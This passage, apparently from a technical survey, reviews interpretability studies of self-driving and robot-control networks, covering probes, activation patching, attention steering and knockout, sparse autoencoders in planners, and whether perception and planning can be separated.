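Changing a layer's activations can have a large effect on the output simply because it disrupts the network. Averaging the activations from a scene with a car on the left and one with a car on the right gives half a car in both places, which no real image produces. Patching can combine the red light of one scene with the moving traffic of another. The output may then change because the later layers receive activations unlike those they saw in training, as also happens when a tester blanks the cameras. Small changes that move the output in the predicted direction are therefore better evidence than large changes that merely alter it.

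An effect near zero can mislead too. If two tokens both hold the distance to the car ahead, replacing just one with an average may leave the plan unchanged even though the plan depends on that distance. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries earlier information past an altered layer. Changing groups of tokens or neighbouring layers together can reveal dependencies that single changes miss, but larger changes are more likely to create activations unlike those the network normally produces.

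### Changing where a network expects another car to go

Jeon and colleagues, at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology (GIST) and New York University, used probes and interventions to study three driving models. The first was trained by behaviour cloning on up to 80,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the second by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once, and the researchers treated one of them as the model's own car.

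All three models take vehicle and map data as input, not camera images. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning models, for example, receive the car's own state, data on up to 127 other vehicles, and the nearest 200 points of the road map. A camera-based network would first have to extract this information from pixels, so the study covers roughly the processing that comes after perception.

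The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid, with cells about 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would be in 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. Other probes predicted the car's own future cell. In the behaviour-cloning model, F1 scores were below 10 out of 100 for other vehicles and above 50 for the car itself. After training on 80,000 scenes, probes for other vehicles scored 6.1 points higher than probes on the raw input at 1 second, but only 1.6 points higher at 4 seconds.

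Other vehicles' positions were slightly easier to read from an early layer of this model than from a late one. The car's own position 1 second ahead was easier to read from the late layer, by 1.9 points. One would expect this if the layers gradually replaced information about the scene with a plan. But the differences are very small, and the car's own position 4 seconds ahead was also easier to read from the early layer.

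Jeon and colleagues removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes to see whether the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning models used those vehicles sensibly. Both models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals when they drove alone, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The researchers conclude that the models partly rely on other vehicles in a spurious way. The training data contain few scenes with a single vehicle, so the models may also have done worse because empty roads were unfamiliar. More training data reduced the problem.

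They then looked at collisions in the simulator. For each grid cell, they compared the average probability *p* that the probe gave to another vehicle being there shortly before a crash with its average *p̄* over whole drives:

signal = (*p* − *p̄*) / *p̄*

In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal was weak and spread out at 40, 30 and 20 steps before the collision. It concentrated near the car only in the last 10 steps (1 second). A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data.

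Jeon and colleagues say that the models represent the other vehicle too late to avoid it. This fits the data, but they analyzed only drives that ended in a collision. If the signal is equally late before near misses, its lateness can't explain why some drives end in a crash. Comparing these drives with ones in which the model avoided a collision would help settle this.

The intervention tested whether a model's expectation about another vehicle affects its own plan. In the behaviour-cloning model, each vehicle has its own list of 128 activations in an early layer. For vehicle *o*, the researchers added the probe's weights for a new grid cell *l*, averaged over the future times *s* in a set *T*:

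*z*′_o = *z*_o + (α / |*T*|) Σ *w*_l(*s*)

They left the lists for all the other vehicles and for the car itself unchanged, then used a probe on a later layer to read the car's plan. In some scenes, they changed another vehicle's expected path so that the car ought to change its route or speed. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

| Model | Plan changed as intended, all cases | After changing another vehicle's path | After correcting a wrong prediction |
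|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 36 of 59 | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 of 58 | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 40 of 64 | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plan changed as intended in a little over 60 percent of cases for each model. The behaviour-cloning model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. The reinforcement-learning model changed its route in 12 of 21 cases and sped up in 11 of 16.

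These results are much better evidence than probe scores alone that information about other vehicles affects planning. But the researchers read the plan with a probe and didn't let the altered activations drive the car, so a changed reading in a late layer doesn't guarantee a changed action. The grid is also too coarse to show small changes. A car that instantly speeds up by 2 metres per second is only 8 metres further on after 4 seconds, which may leave it in the same 12.5-metre cell. This could explain some of the failures to speed up.

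Information that bypasses the changed activations could explain other failures. In the behaviour-cloning model, the early attention layer mixes the car's own activations with those of other vehicles. The car's activations may already have contained the other vehicle's original position when the researchers intervened, and the researchers left them unchanged.

The study lacks a systematic control for the 60 percent figure. The researchers tried random grid cells in a few examples. The plan stayed the same in some, but went to the wrong place or zigzagged in others. Without a count of how often random changes alter the plan, it is hard to say how much of the effect depends on putting the other vehicle in the right place.

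### Increasing attention to the car ahead

Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, intervened on NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a camera-based vision-language-action model. The model writes a short explanation of its planned manoeuvre, and a trajectory decoder then refines random noise into 64 positions covering 6.4 seconds.

The researchers changed how much attention the model paid to the car ahead. An attention layer gives each token in the input a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the tokens' contents. A separate detector found the car in the front-camera image, and software identified the tokens covering it. The researchers then added a bias *b* to the scores of those tokens. If the tokens originally had a share *m* of the attention, their new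 share is

*m*′ = *m*e^b / (1 − *m* + *m*e^b)

The largest bias was 4, which multiplies the tokens' weight by about 55 before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

Alpamayo's random noise makes the effect of the bias hard to measure. In three scenes with five random seeds each, trajectories from different seeds were 3.23 metres apart on average, even without bias. The bias shifted trajectories by 0.107 metres on average, about 30 times less. Prasad and colleagues therefore compared runs with and without the bias using the same seed, so that both started from identical noise. When the bias was set to zero, the two trajectories matched exactly, so any difference in the other comparisons came from the bias.

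In 50 simulated lane-change scenes with the bias applied to the last 8 layers, the average sideways shift grew from under 1 centimetre at a bias of 0.5 to about 17 centimetres at a bias of 4. The largest shift in any scene was about 140 centimetres. The researchers then applied a bias of 4 to different sets of layers in five scenes.

| Layers with the bias | Average shift | Average of the largest sideways shifts |
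|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Middle 8 | 9.7 cm | 11.5 cm |
| Last 4 | 11.5 cm | 13.0 cm |
| Last 8 | 16.7 cm | 57.8 cm |
| Last 16 | 42.0 cm | 109.2 cm |
| All 36 | 67.6 cm | 205.5 cm |

The trajectory often moved towards the side where the other car was, so extra attention to a hazard doesn't necessarily make the plan safer. The shift may also be a response to any disturbance of this size rather than to the car ahead. Prasad and colleagues didn't test this by biasing an equal number of tokens showing something else, such as the background or another vehicle, and they call that the most important missing experiment.

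The written explanation never changed, even when the researchers made text generation more random. But a log of every attention call showed that the intervention never reached the part of the model that generates text. The intervention worked by editing a table of attention scores called a mask, and the software that generated the text used a faster attention routine without one. The unchanged text therefore doesn't show how that part would respond, so it isn't evidence that the model's reasoning is robust and only its trajectory is sensitive.

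It also doesn't show whether the explanation influences the trajectory. Testing that requires changing the text itself. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-R1's trajectory changed by an average of 0.03 metres for one type of edit and 0.48 metres for another. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested five contradictory explanations on the later Alpamayo-1.5 in one scene, and the path stayed nearly the same provided the model also had its camera input and motion history. The decoder has several sources of information, so one can have little effect while the others are available.

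### Late control or a late reading point

Biasing the last 8 layers moved Alpamayo's trajectory about eight times as far as biasing the first 8. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the trajectory decoder reads the stored keys and values of the matching layer of the language model. The decoder therefore reads image information at every depth, which makes it doubtful that early layers do perception and late layers do control.

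The bias acted only while the decoder was running, after the language model had processed the images without it. So the experiment compares the places where the decoder reads image information. Because it doesn't intervene on the layers that produced that information, it can't show where in the language model perception ends and planning begins.

Even as a comparison of reading points, the test isn't quite fair, because the same bias has a different effect depending on how much attention the tokens already had. With a bias of 4, an original share of 1 percent becomes 36 percent, while a share of 0.01 percent becomes only 0.5 percent. The first 8 layers may have had little effect because the car's tokens already received little attention there. The early and middle layers also had more effect in combination. Adding the first 20 layers to the last 16 increased the shift by 25.6 centimetres,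 more than the last 8 layers produced alone.

Attention knockout is the opposite intervention. It sets selected attention scores to minus infinity, so one group of tokens can't attend to another. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used it on two models that control robot arms, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and measured how often each completed simulated tasks. The tasks were split into four groups, with 200 attempts per group. The averages below cover all four groups, with the block applied in every layer.

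| What the action tokens could read | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Text only | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Images only | 83.1% | 0% |

π0.5 clearly needs direct access to the images while it produces an action. OpenVLA can sometimes manage without it, presumably because its text tokens have already taken in information from the images. As a control, blocking only the instruction tokens in π0.5 cost 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 14 for all the text. Much of the larger loss may therefore come from tokens that carry no instruction, such as the one marking a new line.

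Shi and colleagues also blocked one layer at a time. On the hardest group of tasks, preventing π0.5's action tokens from reading the images at a single layer reduced its success rate from 93.5 to 4 percent. OpenVLA was vulnerable across a wider range of layers. Because information can bypass one blocked layer through the residual stream, they also blocked groups of three, five and seven neighbouring layers.

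A sharp drop at one layer shows that the action tokens need information from the images at that layer. The image tokens could have contained a usable description of the scene several layers earlier, or most of the planning could happen in the action tokens several layers later. Shi and colleagues note that knockout tests whether a pathway is necessary, and that testing whether it is sufficient would require other interventions, such as patching.

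One of their results also shows that a block can itself cause a failure. When they stopped image and text tokens from exchanging information before π0.5 began to produce actions, success on the hardest group of tasks fell to zero. When they also prevented the action tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5 percent. The robot completed most of those tasks without the exchange, so the exchange can't have been essential for them. The isolated text tokens probably contained something unfamiliar that disrupted the actions until the second block hid them. In the other three groups, the second block did not help.

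A better way to find where a decision forms is to give the network conflicting inputs. In VLG-Drive, the route command goes into both the vision-language model that computes part of the image features and the planner. A researcher could compute the features at a junction with the command "left", then give them to the planner with the command "right". If the planned path turns right, the planner makes the choice, whereas a left turn means the features already contain it. The two commands always agree in training, so a path between the two exits might only be an error caused by the unfamiliar conflict. Testing other decisions, such as when to brake, would require pairs of scenes with the same command.

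## Breaking one layer into sparse features

Probes and interventions test for things that a researcher has already thought of, such as the lane offset or the car ahead. A researcher would be unlikely to fit a probe for billboards before seeing a planner brake at one. To find features they hadn't thought of, researchers could go through a layer's units one by one and note which scenes activate each, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

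In 2026, two teams tried to avoid this problem in driving planners by using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* comes from Purdue University. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) report work at the car supplier AUMOVIO in *Driving the Wrong Way*.

### Several meanings in one unit

The usual explanation for units with several meanings is superposition. A network may store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern across many units.

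Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three things. A car ahead adds (1, 0) to the activations, a red light adds (−0.5, 0.87), and a left bend adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes for all three, so no single label fits it. The two activations together still identify any one of the three when it is present alone. They also identify a red light on a left bend, which gives (−1, 0). But all three together give (0, 0), the same as an empty road. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

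Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

*z* = Σ *a*ⱼ**f**ⱼ

where *z* is the list of activations, each **f**ⱼ is a feature's direction, and *a*ⱼ is its strength. There are many more directions than units, but most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions and strengths. It trains on saved activations from one layer of the frozen driving network, as a probe does, but without any labels. For each list *z*, it takes three steps:

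1. The encoder multiplies *z* by a matrix *E*, which gives one number per feature.
2. Top-k selection keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the others to zero. A ReLU then removes any negative ones.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

In symbols,

*a* = ReLU(TopK(*Ez*, *k*))  and  *ẑ* = *Da*

where the columns of *D* are the feature directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖². Older versions have no top-k step and instead add a penalty λ Σ|*a*ⱼ| to the loss, which pushes most strengths towards zero.

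In the two-unit example, suppose *k* is 2 and *E* and *D* both contain the three true directions. For a car ahead, the encoder gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The autoencoder keeps only the first, and the reconstruction is perfect. For a red light on a left bend, the encoder gives −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The autoencoder picks the right two features but at half their true strength, so it rebuilds (−0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0).

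With top-k selection, the reconstruction error can't train a feature that never makes the top *k*, because it can't change the weights of a feature with zero strength. The Purdue team therefore adds a second, smaller loss that trains features inactive for 500 training steps to reconstruct *z* − *ẑ*, the part of the activations that the active features failed to reconstruct. Motzkus and Bernhard instead add a term that raises the encoder's output for inactive features until some of them are selected again.

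The trained autoencoder gives a direction for each feature but doesn't label it, so a person has to look at the scenes that activate the feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

### Choosing the layer and the size

Motzkus and Bernhard wanted a layer that summarizes all the planner's inputs and affects its prediction. The layer also had to be moderately wide, with a list of about 256 numbers for each candidate trajectory. They chose the layer just before the planner scores its candidates. That is sensible for explaining a score, but their criteria rule out any layer that only describes the scene. Looking for a boundary between perception and planning would require autoencoders at several depths.

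An autoencoder with too few features has to use one feature for several things. If it has too many, it can split one thing across several features or memorize individual scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard compared autoencoders of several sizes on GTRS, a planner that scores a large set of candidate trajectories. The table shows their top-k versions.

| Features | *k* | Never active | Variance explained | Best match to ego state | Driving score |
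|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |

The ego-state column shows the correlation between each ego variable, such as speed, and the feature that correlates with it most closely, averaged over all the variables. The last column shows the planner's score when it ran on the reconstructed activations *ẑ*. It scored 0.524 on the original activations, without an autoencoder.

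The researchers chose 256 features, which gave the best reconstruction and the closest match to the ego state. The driving scores deserve more attention than the paper gives them. The autoencoder with 128 features explained 98 percent of the variance, yet inserting it lowered the planner's score by a fifth. Inserting the largest autoencoder raised the score above the original planner's, although it only reconstructed the activations imperfectly. Reconstruction errors alone can evidently lower this score by 0.1 or raise it by 0.03.

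Other quality scores may not show which size to choose either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the standard scores for language models. Two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. When Chanin trained four similar variants from three random starts each, the variants differed by more than the noise on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The driving table has one result per setting, so some of its differences may also be due to chance.

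### A planner with one camera

The Purdue team built its own planner, which receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route intent (straight, left or right). A pretrained vision network, the backbone, turns the image into 1,024 visual tokens of 384 numbers each. The team froze the backbone and trained a small convolutional adapter to adjust its output.

Past motion and route intent enter through a single extra token, the query. Four transformer blocks update only the query, using information from the visual tokens. The planner generates 50 candidate five-second trajectories from the query's final 384 numbers, and a scoring network picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The average error was 1.40 metres in open-loop tests on Waymo recordings, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 for three similar planners.

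This is only partly end-to-end training, because the backbone is frozen and the adapter also learns from estimated depth maps. The study can't show how joint training would have affected the backbone.

The researchers trained an autoencoder after each block, each with 384 features, 24 of which were active at a time. They focused on the last block, where 340 features were active in at least one of 106,360 validation frames. Features that tended to be active in the same frames formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each frame to its most active group gave the correct route intent 98.3 percent of the time.

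That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives the route intent and speed as inputs, and the query starts from the route intent. The groups show that this information is still present after four blocks, but the planner didn't have to infer it from the image.

### Where the variation comes from

To separate the inputs, the Purdue team took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three route intents and two artificial histories. In one history the car was standing still, and in the other it was moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. This gave 54,000 sets of feature strengths. An analysis of variance then splits each strength into

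*a* = μ + *I* + *R* + *H* + *IR* + *IH* + *RH* + *IRH*

where μ is the overall average. *I* is the amount by which the average for one image differs from μ, and *R* and *H* are the same for route intent and ego history. The remaining terms are interactions. *IR*, for example, is the part of the response to an image and an intent together that their separate effects don't account for. Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all runs and features gives its share of the variation.

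| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Ego history alone | 24.0% |
| Intent × history | 16.9% |
| Image × intent | 7.2% |
| Image × history | 6.9% |
| Image × intent × history | 4.4% |

The three interactions that involve the image add up to 18.5 percent. About a third of the variation therefore depends on the image in some way, and the other two thirds would be the same whatever the camera showed.

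An interaction share can understate how much a layer depends on combinations of image and history. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when the light is red and the car is moving, and 0 in the other three combinations of light and motion. It responds only to the combination, yet the analysis attributes its variation equally to the image alone, the history alone, and their interaction. A layer made up entirely of such features would therefore have an interaction share of only 33 percent.

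These results suggest that the final query isn't a finished description of the scene that a later part of the network acts on. These features change a great deal when the route intent changes from left to right, whereas a description of the road should stay the same.

"Controller" is a better name for the layer, but the decomposition doesn't prove that it is right. A controller's output also depends on the image, because the car has to stop for a red light. Image effects and interactions would appear both in a layer that held only the finished plan and in one that held the scene, the route and the car's speed before they were turned into a plan. The shares show which inputs a feature depends on, but not whether it represents the red light or the decision to brake.

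The percentages also depend on the test conditions. If the two histories had been at 5 and 6 metres per second instead of stationary and moving, the history share would almost certainly have been smaller and the image share larger. Some combinations must have been unlike anything in training, such as a stationary history with an image from a fast road. The autoencoder may also add interactions, because only 24 features can be active at once. When a change of intent activates some features, it can push others out of the top 24 even if the planner's response to the image hasn't changed.

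### Editing the image

A more direct way to find features tied to the scene is to change one object in the image and nothing else. The Purdue team used an object detector and a vision-language model to propose an edit for each of 1,000 scenes, and an image generator to make it. This produced 615 edited images. A green light became red in 193 of them, a pedestrian appeared in 145, a red light became green in 95, and a stop sign appeared in 46. The rest had other changes to lights, signs or pedestrians. Past motion and route intent stayed the same, so any change in the features came from the image.

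In one scene, changing the traffic light from green to red changed a few features sharply, and the chosen trajectory switched from driving on to stopping. In another edit, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so the features could have responded to any of these changes. In a third, a clearly visible stop sign shortened the planned path only slightly.

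The researchers then asked whether features that respond to a reason to stop also make the car brake. For each feature, they compared its average change when an edit added a red light, stop sign or pedestrian with the change in planned braking when they raised the feature's strength directly and ran the rest of the planner.

Among the features that responded most to these edits, a feature's response and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The correlation between them was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the effect on braking. This match is weak, although the researchers call it moderate. A feature labelled "red light" because it responds to red lights may contribute little to braking or even reduce it.

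Some features do clearly affect the output. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes the researchers tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. The feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so anyone going by its group alone would have labeled it differently.

Ordinary correlations can mislead in the same way. For 270 features, the team measured how each one correlated with the planner's output in unedited scenes and compared that with the effect of raising it. The two measures agreed fairly well for sideways movement, with a correlation of 0.69, but not for the curvature of the path, where the correlation was −0.29. Features that accompany sharp curves tended, if anything, to straighten the path when raised.

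### Using the features to choose better trajectories

The Purdue team also tested whether the features could improve the planner. They trained a small adapter that takes in the feature strengths, a candidate trajectory and its predicted error, and corrects the prediction. They left the planner and its 50 candidates unchanged, so the adapter could only affect which candidate was chosen.

| Input to the adapter | Reduction in trajectory error | Average rank of the chosen trajectory |
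|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original activations | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Encoder trained from a random start | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| Sparse features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The original activations gave 80 percent of the improvement without any autoencoder. The randomly initialized encoder, which had the same structure as the autoencoder's but learned only from the adapter's task, did about as well. The sparse features beat these two controls by about a centimetre, on an error of 1.40 metres.

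At best, the sparse features make the information in the original activations easier for the adapter to use. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers used the same validation recordings to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, which could explain a lead this small.

### "Car ahead" features

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, on the NAVSIM benchmark, which rates planned trajectories in recorded scenes. GTRS has a separate output, or scoring head, for each aspect of a trajectory, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. iPad starts with a set of trajectories, refines them over several rounds, and mainly predicts an overall score.

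The researchers grouped GTRS features that were active in similar scenes. One group responded to a vehicle ahead, with some features more sensitive to its distance and others to its type or colour. To measure the group's influence, they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on each head. They then took the features with the largest estimated effects, set each in turn to its average strength, and measured the change in the head's output.

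The "car ahead" features affected every scoring head. Most of these links make sense, since the car in front limits progress and usually follows a safe line along the road. The link to traffic-light compliance is more suspicious. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to co-occurrence, because a car close in front often means that both cars are waiting at a junction. The planner may therefore score traffic-light compliance partly from the car ahead rather than from the light alone.

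Broad influence on its own is weak evidence that the network has no boundary between perception and control. A modular planner that received "car, 12 metres ahead" from a separate detector would also use it to assess progress, collisions and lane changes. The researchers' method of mapping links may also exaggerate the breadth. They kept a link if its effect exceeded a set fraction of the largest effect on the same head. If they compared only the "car ahead" features with one another, every head was bound to keep at least one link, however weak.

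A further test supports the label better. For trajectories that would probably hit the car in front, the same features influenced the two collision-related heads much more strongly. The features are computed separately for each candidate trajectory, so they can combine the presence of a car with the path being considered. An ordinary list of detected objects is the same for every candidate.

In iPad, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the activity of any feature, and there was no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. Both results indicate that the planner doesn't use it. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data also ignore their rear cameras, but they didn't show this. Blanking the camera and comparing trajectories would have revealed the problem without an autoencoder.

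### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also set three GTRS features to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The table gives the results NAVSIM measured, not those the planner predicted.

| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
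| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, which put it 0.069 above the original planner's score of 0.524 without an autoencoder. The planner became more cautious, choosing trajectories that kept to its lane and covered less distance.

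Whether this gain would hold up on new recordings depends on how the researchers chose the features. They used a "reference dataset" for the analysis and the NAVSIM evaluation set for the scores, but they don't say whether the two overlapped. If they did, the researchers may have picked features that happen to be harmful in those scenes, and the gain would be higher than on new recordings.

The study also did not test three randomly chosen features for comparison. This matters because inserting different autoencoders, with no features switched off, produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552. A fair test would choose the features using one set of drives, score them on another, and repeat the experiment with many random sets of three.

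The researchers picked feature 177 for its effect on the scoring heads and don't say what it represents in the scene. So even if the gain is real and switching the feature off is a useful repair, the result doesn't show whether the planner perceived the road incorrectly or perceived it correctly and gave progress too much weight.

### Speed directions in motion forecasts

An earlier study, *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024), avoids some of these problems by starting from quantities with known values. It examines transformers that forecast where road users will go. Like the models Jeon and colleagues studied, these transformers receive movement and map data instead of camera images.

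The researchers collected activations for fast and slow road users, took the differences, and found the main direction along which those differences varied. Adding this direction to the activations should raise the forecast speed. They computed similar directions for acceleration, for turning left or right, and for pedestrian or vehicle. They then recomputed the directions from a sparse autoencoder's features and converted them back into ordinary activations.

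The autoencoder only slightly improved on the simple method. It made the effect on speed more nearly proportional to the size of the change along the speed direction, raising the R² of a straight-line fit from 0.969 to 0.984. Among autoencoders with 16 to 512 features, the best had 128, the same as the width of the layer.

Taş and Wagner also tested the speed direction on recordings they had altered so that everyone drove at about half speed, which the model had not seen in training. Adding the direction, at a strength set for a 50 percent speed reduction, lowered the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. They knew the size of the change in advance, so the result shows that the direction controls speed, but not that the method can detect such a change.

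The speed direction was 9.5 degrees from the acceleration direction and 7.8 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction. At such small angles, adding "speed" is almost the same intervention as adding "vehicle", though some similarity makes sense because vehicles are faster than pedestrians. In one example, raising the speed also changed the forecast route, which had been a right turn.

### Are the features really the network's own?

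Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations with known features. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 units, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much rarer than others. All four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The top-k type, which both driving teams used, recovered 43 percent, and 99.9 percent in an easier version where all the features were equally common.

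Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. In the artificial test, rare features were the most likely to be missing, which is a problem for driving because rare events, such as a child running into the road, matter most. But that test had 32 features per unit and the Purdue autoencoder has only one, so the recovery rates may not apply to it. The Purdue dictionary also can't list more features than the layer has units, although doing so was the original reason for using an autoencoder.

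The same researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on language models with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well:

- 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a short description predicts when a feature is active
- 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a given concept in a single feature
- 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

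Each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for a fair amount of learning, so "close to random" is a loose description. When the directions couldn't move at all, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, but they don't present their findings as a verdict on the method. A driving study therefore needs a random baseline, even if its features have plausible labels and measurable effects.

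The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random initialization. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layers of two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired features that pointed in similar directions. Li then switched off each feature in a pair separately, and counted the two resulting changes in the network's output as matching if they differed by at most half the size of the first change.

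Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs matched, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. When Li shuffled the pairs, none matched. So the features aren't arbitrary, but many reflect one training run of the autoencoder rather than the network it describes. The Purdue team used a single random seed, and features 177, 59 and 71 of GTRS also come from one trained autoencoder. An engineer should treat such a feature as part of the planner only if it reappears, with a similar effect, in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed.

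### Mixing just before the output

Both driving studies found features that connect something on the road with something the car does. This is weak support for the remark by NVIDIA's engineers that no clean break separates feature extraction from control, because both teams looked at the last layer before the planner generates or scores its trajectories. Even a planner with a sharp boundary in an earlier layer would have to combine the image, the route and the car's motion by that point.

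The Purdue planner does have a dividing line earlier in the network, at least in which information can reach which part. Its visual tokens never receive the route intent or the past motion, so they can't contain any decision that depends on them. The query starts with only the intent and the past motion and takes in image information block by block, so the image's share of the query's variation must start at zero and rise. This is the reverse of a network that starts with perception and ends with control, and it results from the architecture, not from training. The team has autoencoders for all four blocks, so it could repeat the variance analysis at each one to measure how quickly the image's share grows.

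The visual tokens would be a better place to look for a boundary. If an autoencoder trained on them found separate features for red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, that would suggest the tokens describe the scene. A single feature that was active for all three, but not for a red light facing another road, would look more like a signal to brake, formed before the planner had used the car's speed or route.

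## Building a boundary into the network

The Purdue planner's visual tokens can't contain a decision about the route, because the route isn't an input used to compute them. Designers can impose stricter limits. Engineers can test or replace one side of a cut only if the numbers that cross it keep the same meaning from one training run to the next and the planner has no other source for the same information. Few designs meet both conditions.

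### Perception heads and what the planner reads

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, one of the planners with labelled perception heads. It has separate modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, predicting motion, predicting which patches of ground will be occupied, and planning. The paper argues that going straight from sensors to a plan gives too little assurance of safety and is too hard to interpret in busy city traffic.

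The modules pass each other queries. A query is a list of numbers that gathers information about one thing, such as a nearby car, by attending to the image features. A perception head can decode the query into a box that a person can see on a screen, but the planner receives the query itself. Training adds the two errors together:

L = L_plan + L_box

Both gradients reach the query. L_box trains the query to hold what the head needs to decode a good box, but it doesn't prevent the query from holding other information or make the planner use the numbers that the box was decoded from.

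The conference slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* include a scene in which the detection head missed an object but the planner's attention still fell on it. This may well make the car safer, but it also means the boxes on the screen don't show everything the planner can respond to.

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse the planner performs when it gets only the readable outputs. They started from UniAD and removed two connections that made its plans worse. In this version, the planner receives motion queries and a bird's-eye-view grid, which holds image features for each patch of ground around the car. They then removed both inputs and gave the planner one source at a time, along with the navigation command.

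| What the planner receives | Average error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and motion queries | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| Navigation command only | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Boxes from the motion head | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Motion queries | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Finished map | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| Map queries | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Finished occupancy map | 3.26 m | 1.85% |
| Occupancy queries | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

Replacing motion queries with boxes doubled the error, partly because a box leaves out information, as the estimated position did for the robot arm. The queries probably also carry information about the road that no box displays. With motion queries alone, the planner did almost as well as with the whole grid, even though it had no map, and the movements of other cars would hardly be enough to plan a path round an empty bend.

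The table overstates how much a readable interface hurts planning, because it has no row in which the planner gets the boxes, the map and the occupancy together. A modular system would normally pass on all three.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the perception heads matter if the planner doesn't read them. They let the planner read only the grid and left out one head at a time during training.

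| Head left out of training | Average error | Collisions | Leaves the road | Leaves the human driver's lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Motion | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

So the heads improve the plan even when none of their outputs reach the planner. Their labels change the grid during training, as one would expect from the chain rule. Dropping the mapping head slightly improved the two usual scores, but the planned path left its lane two and a half times as often.

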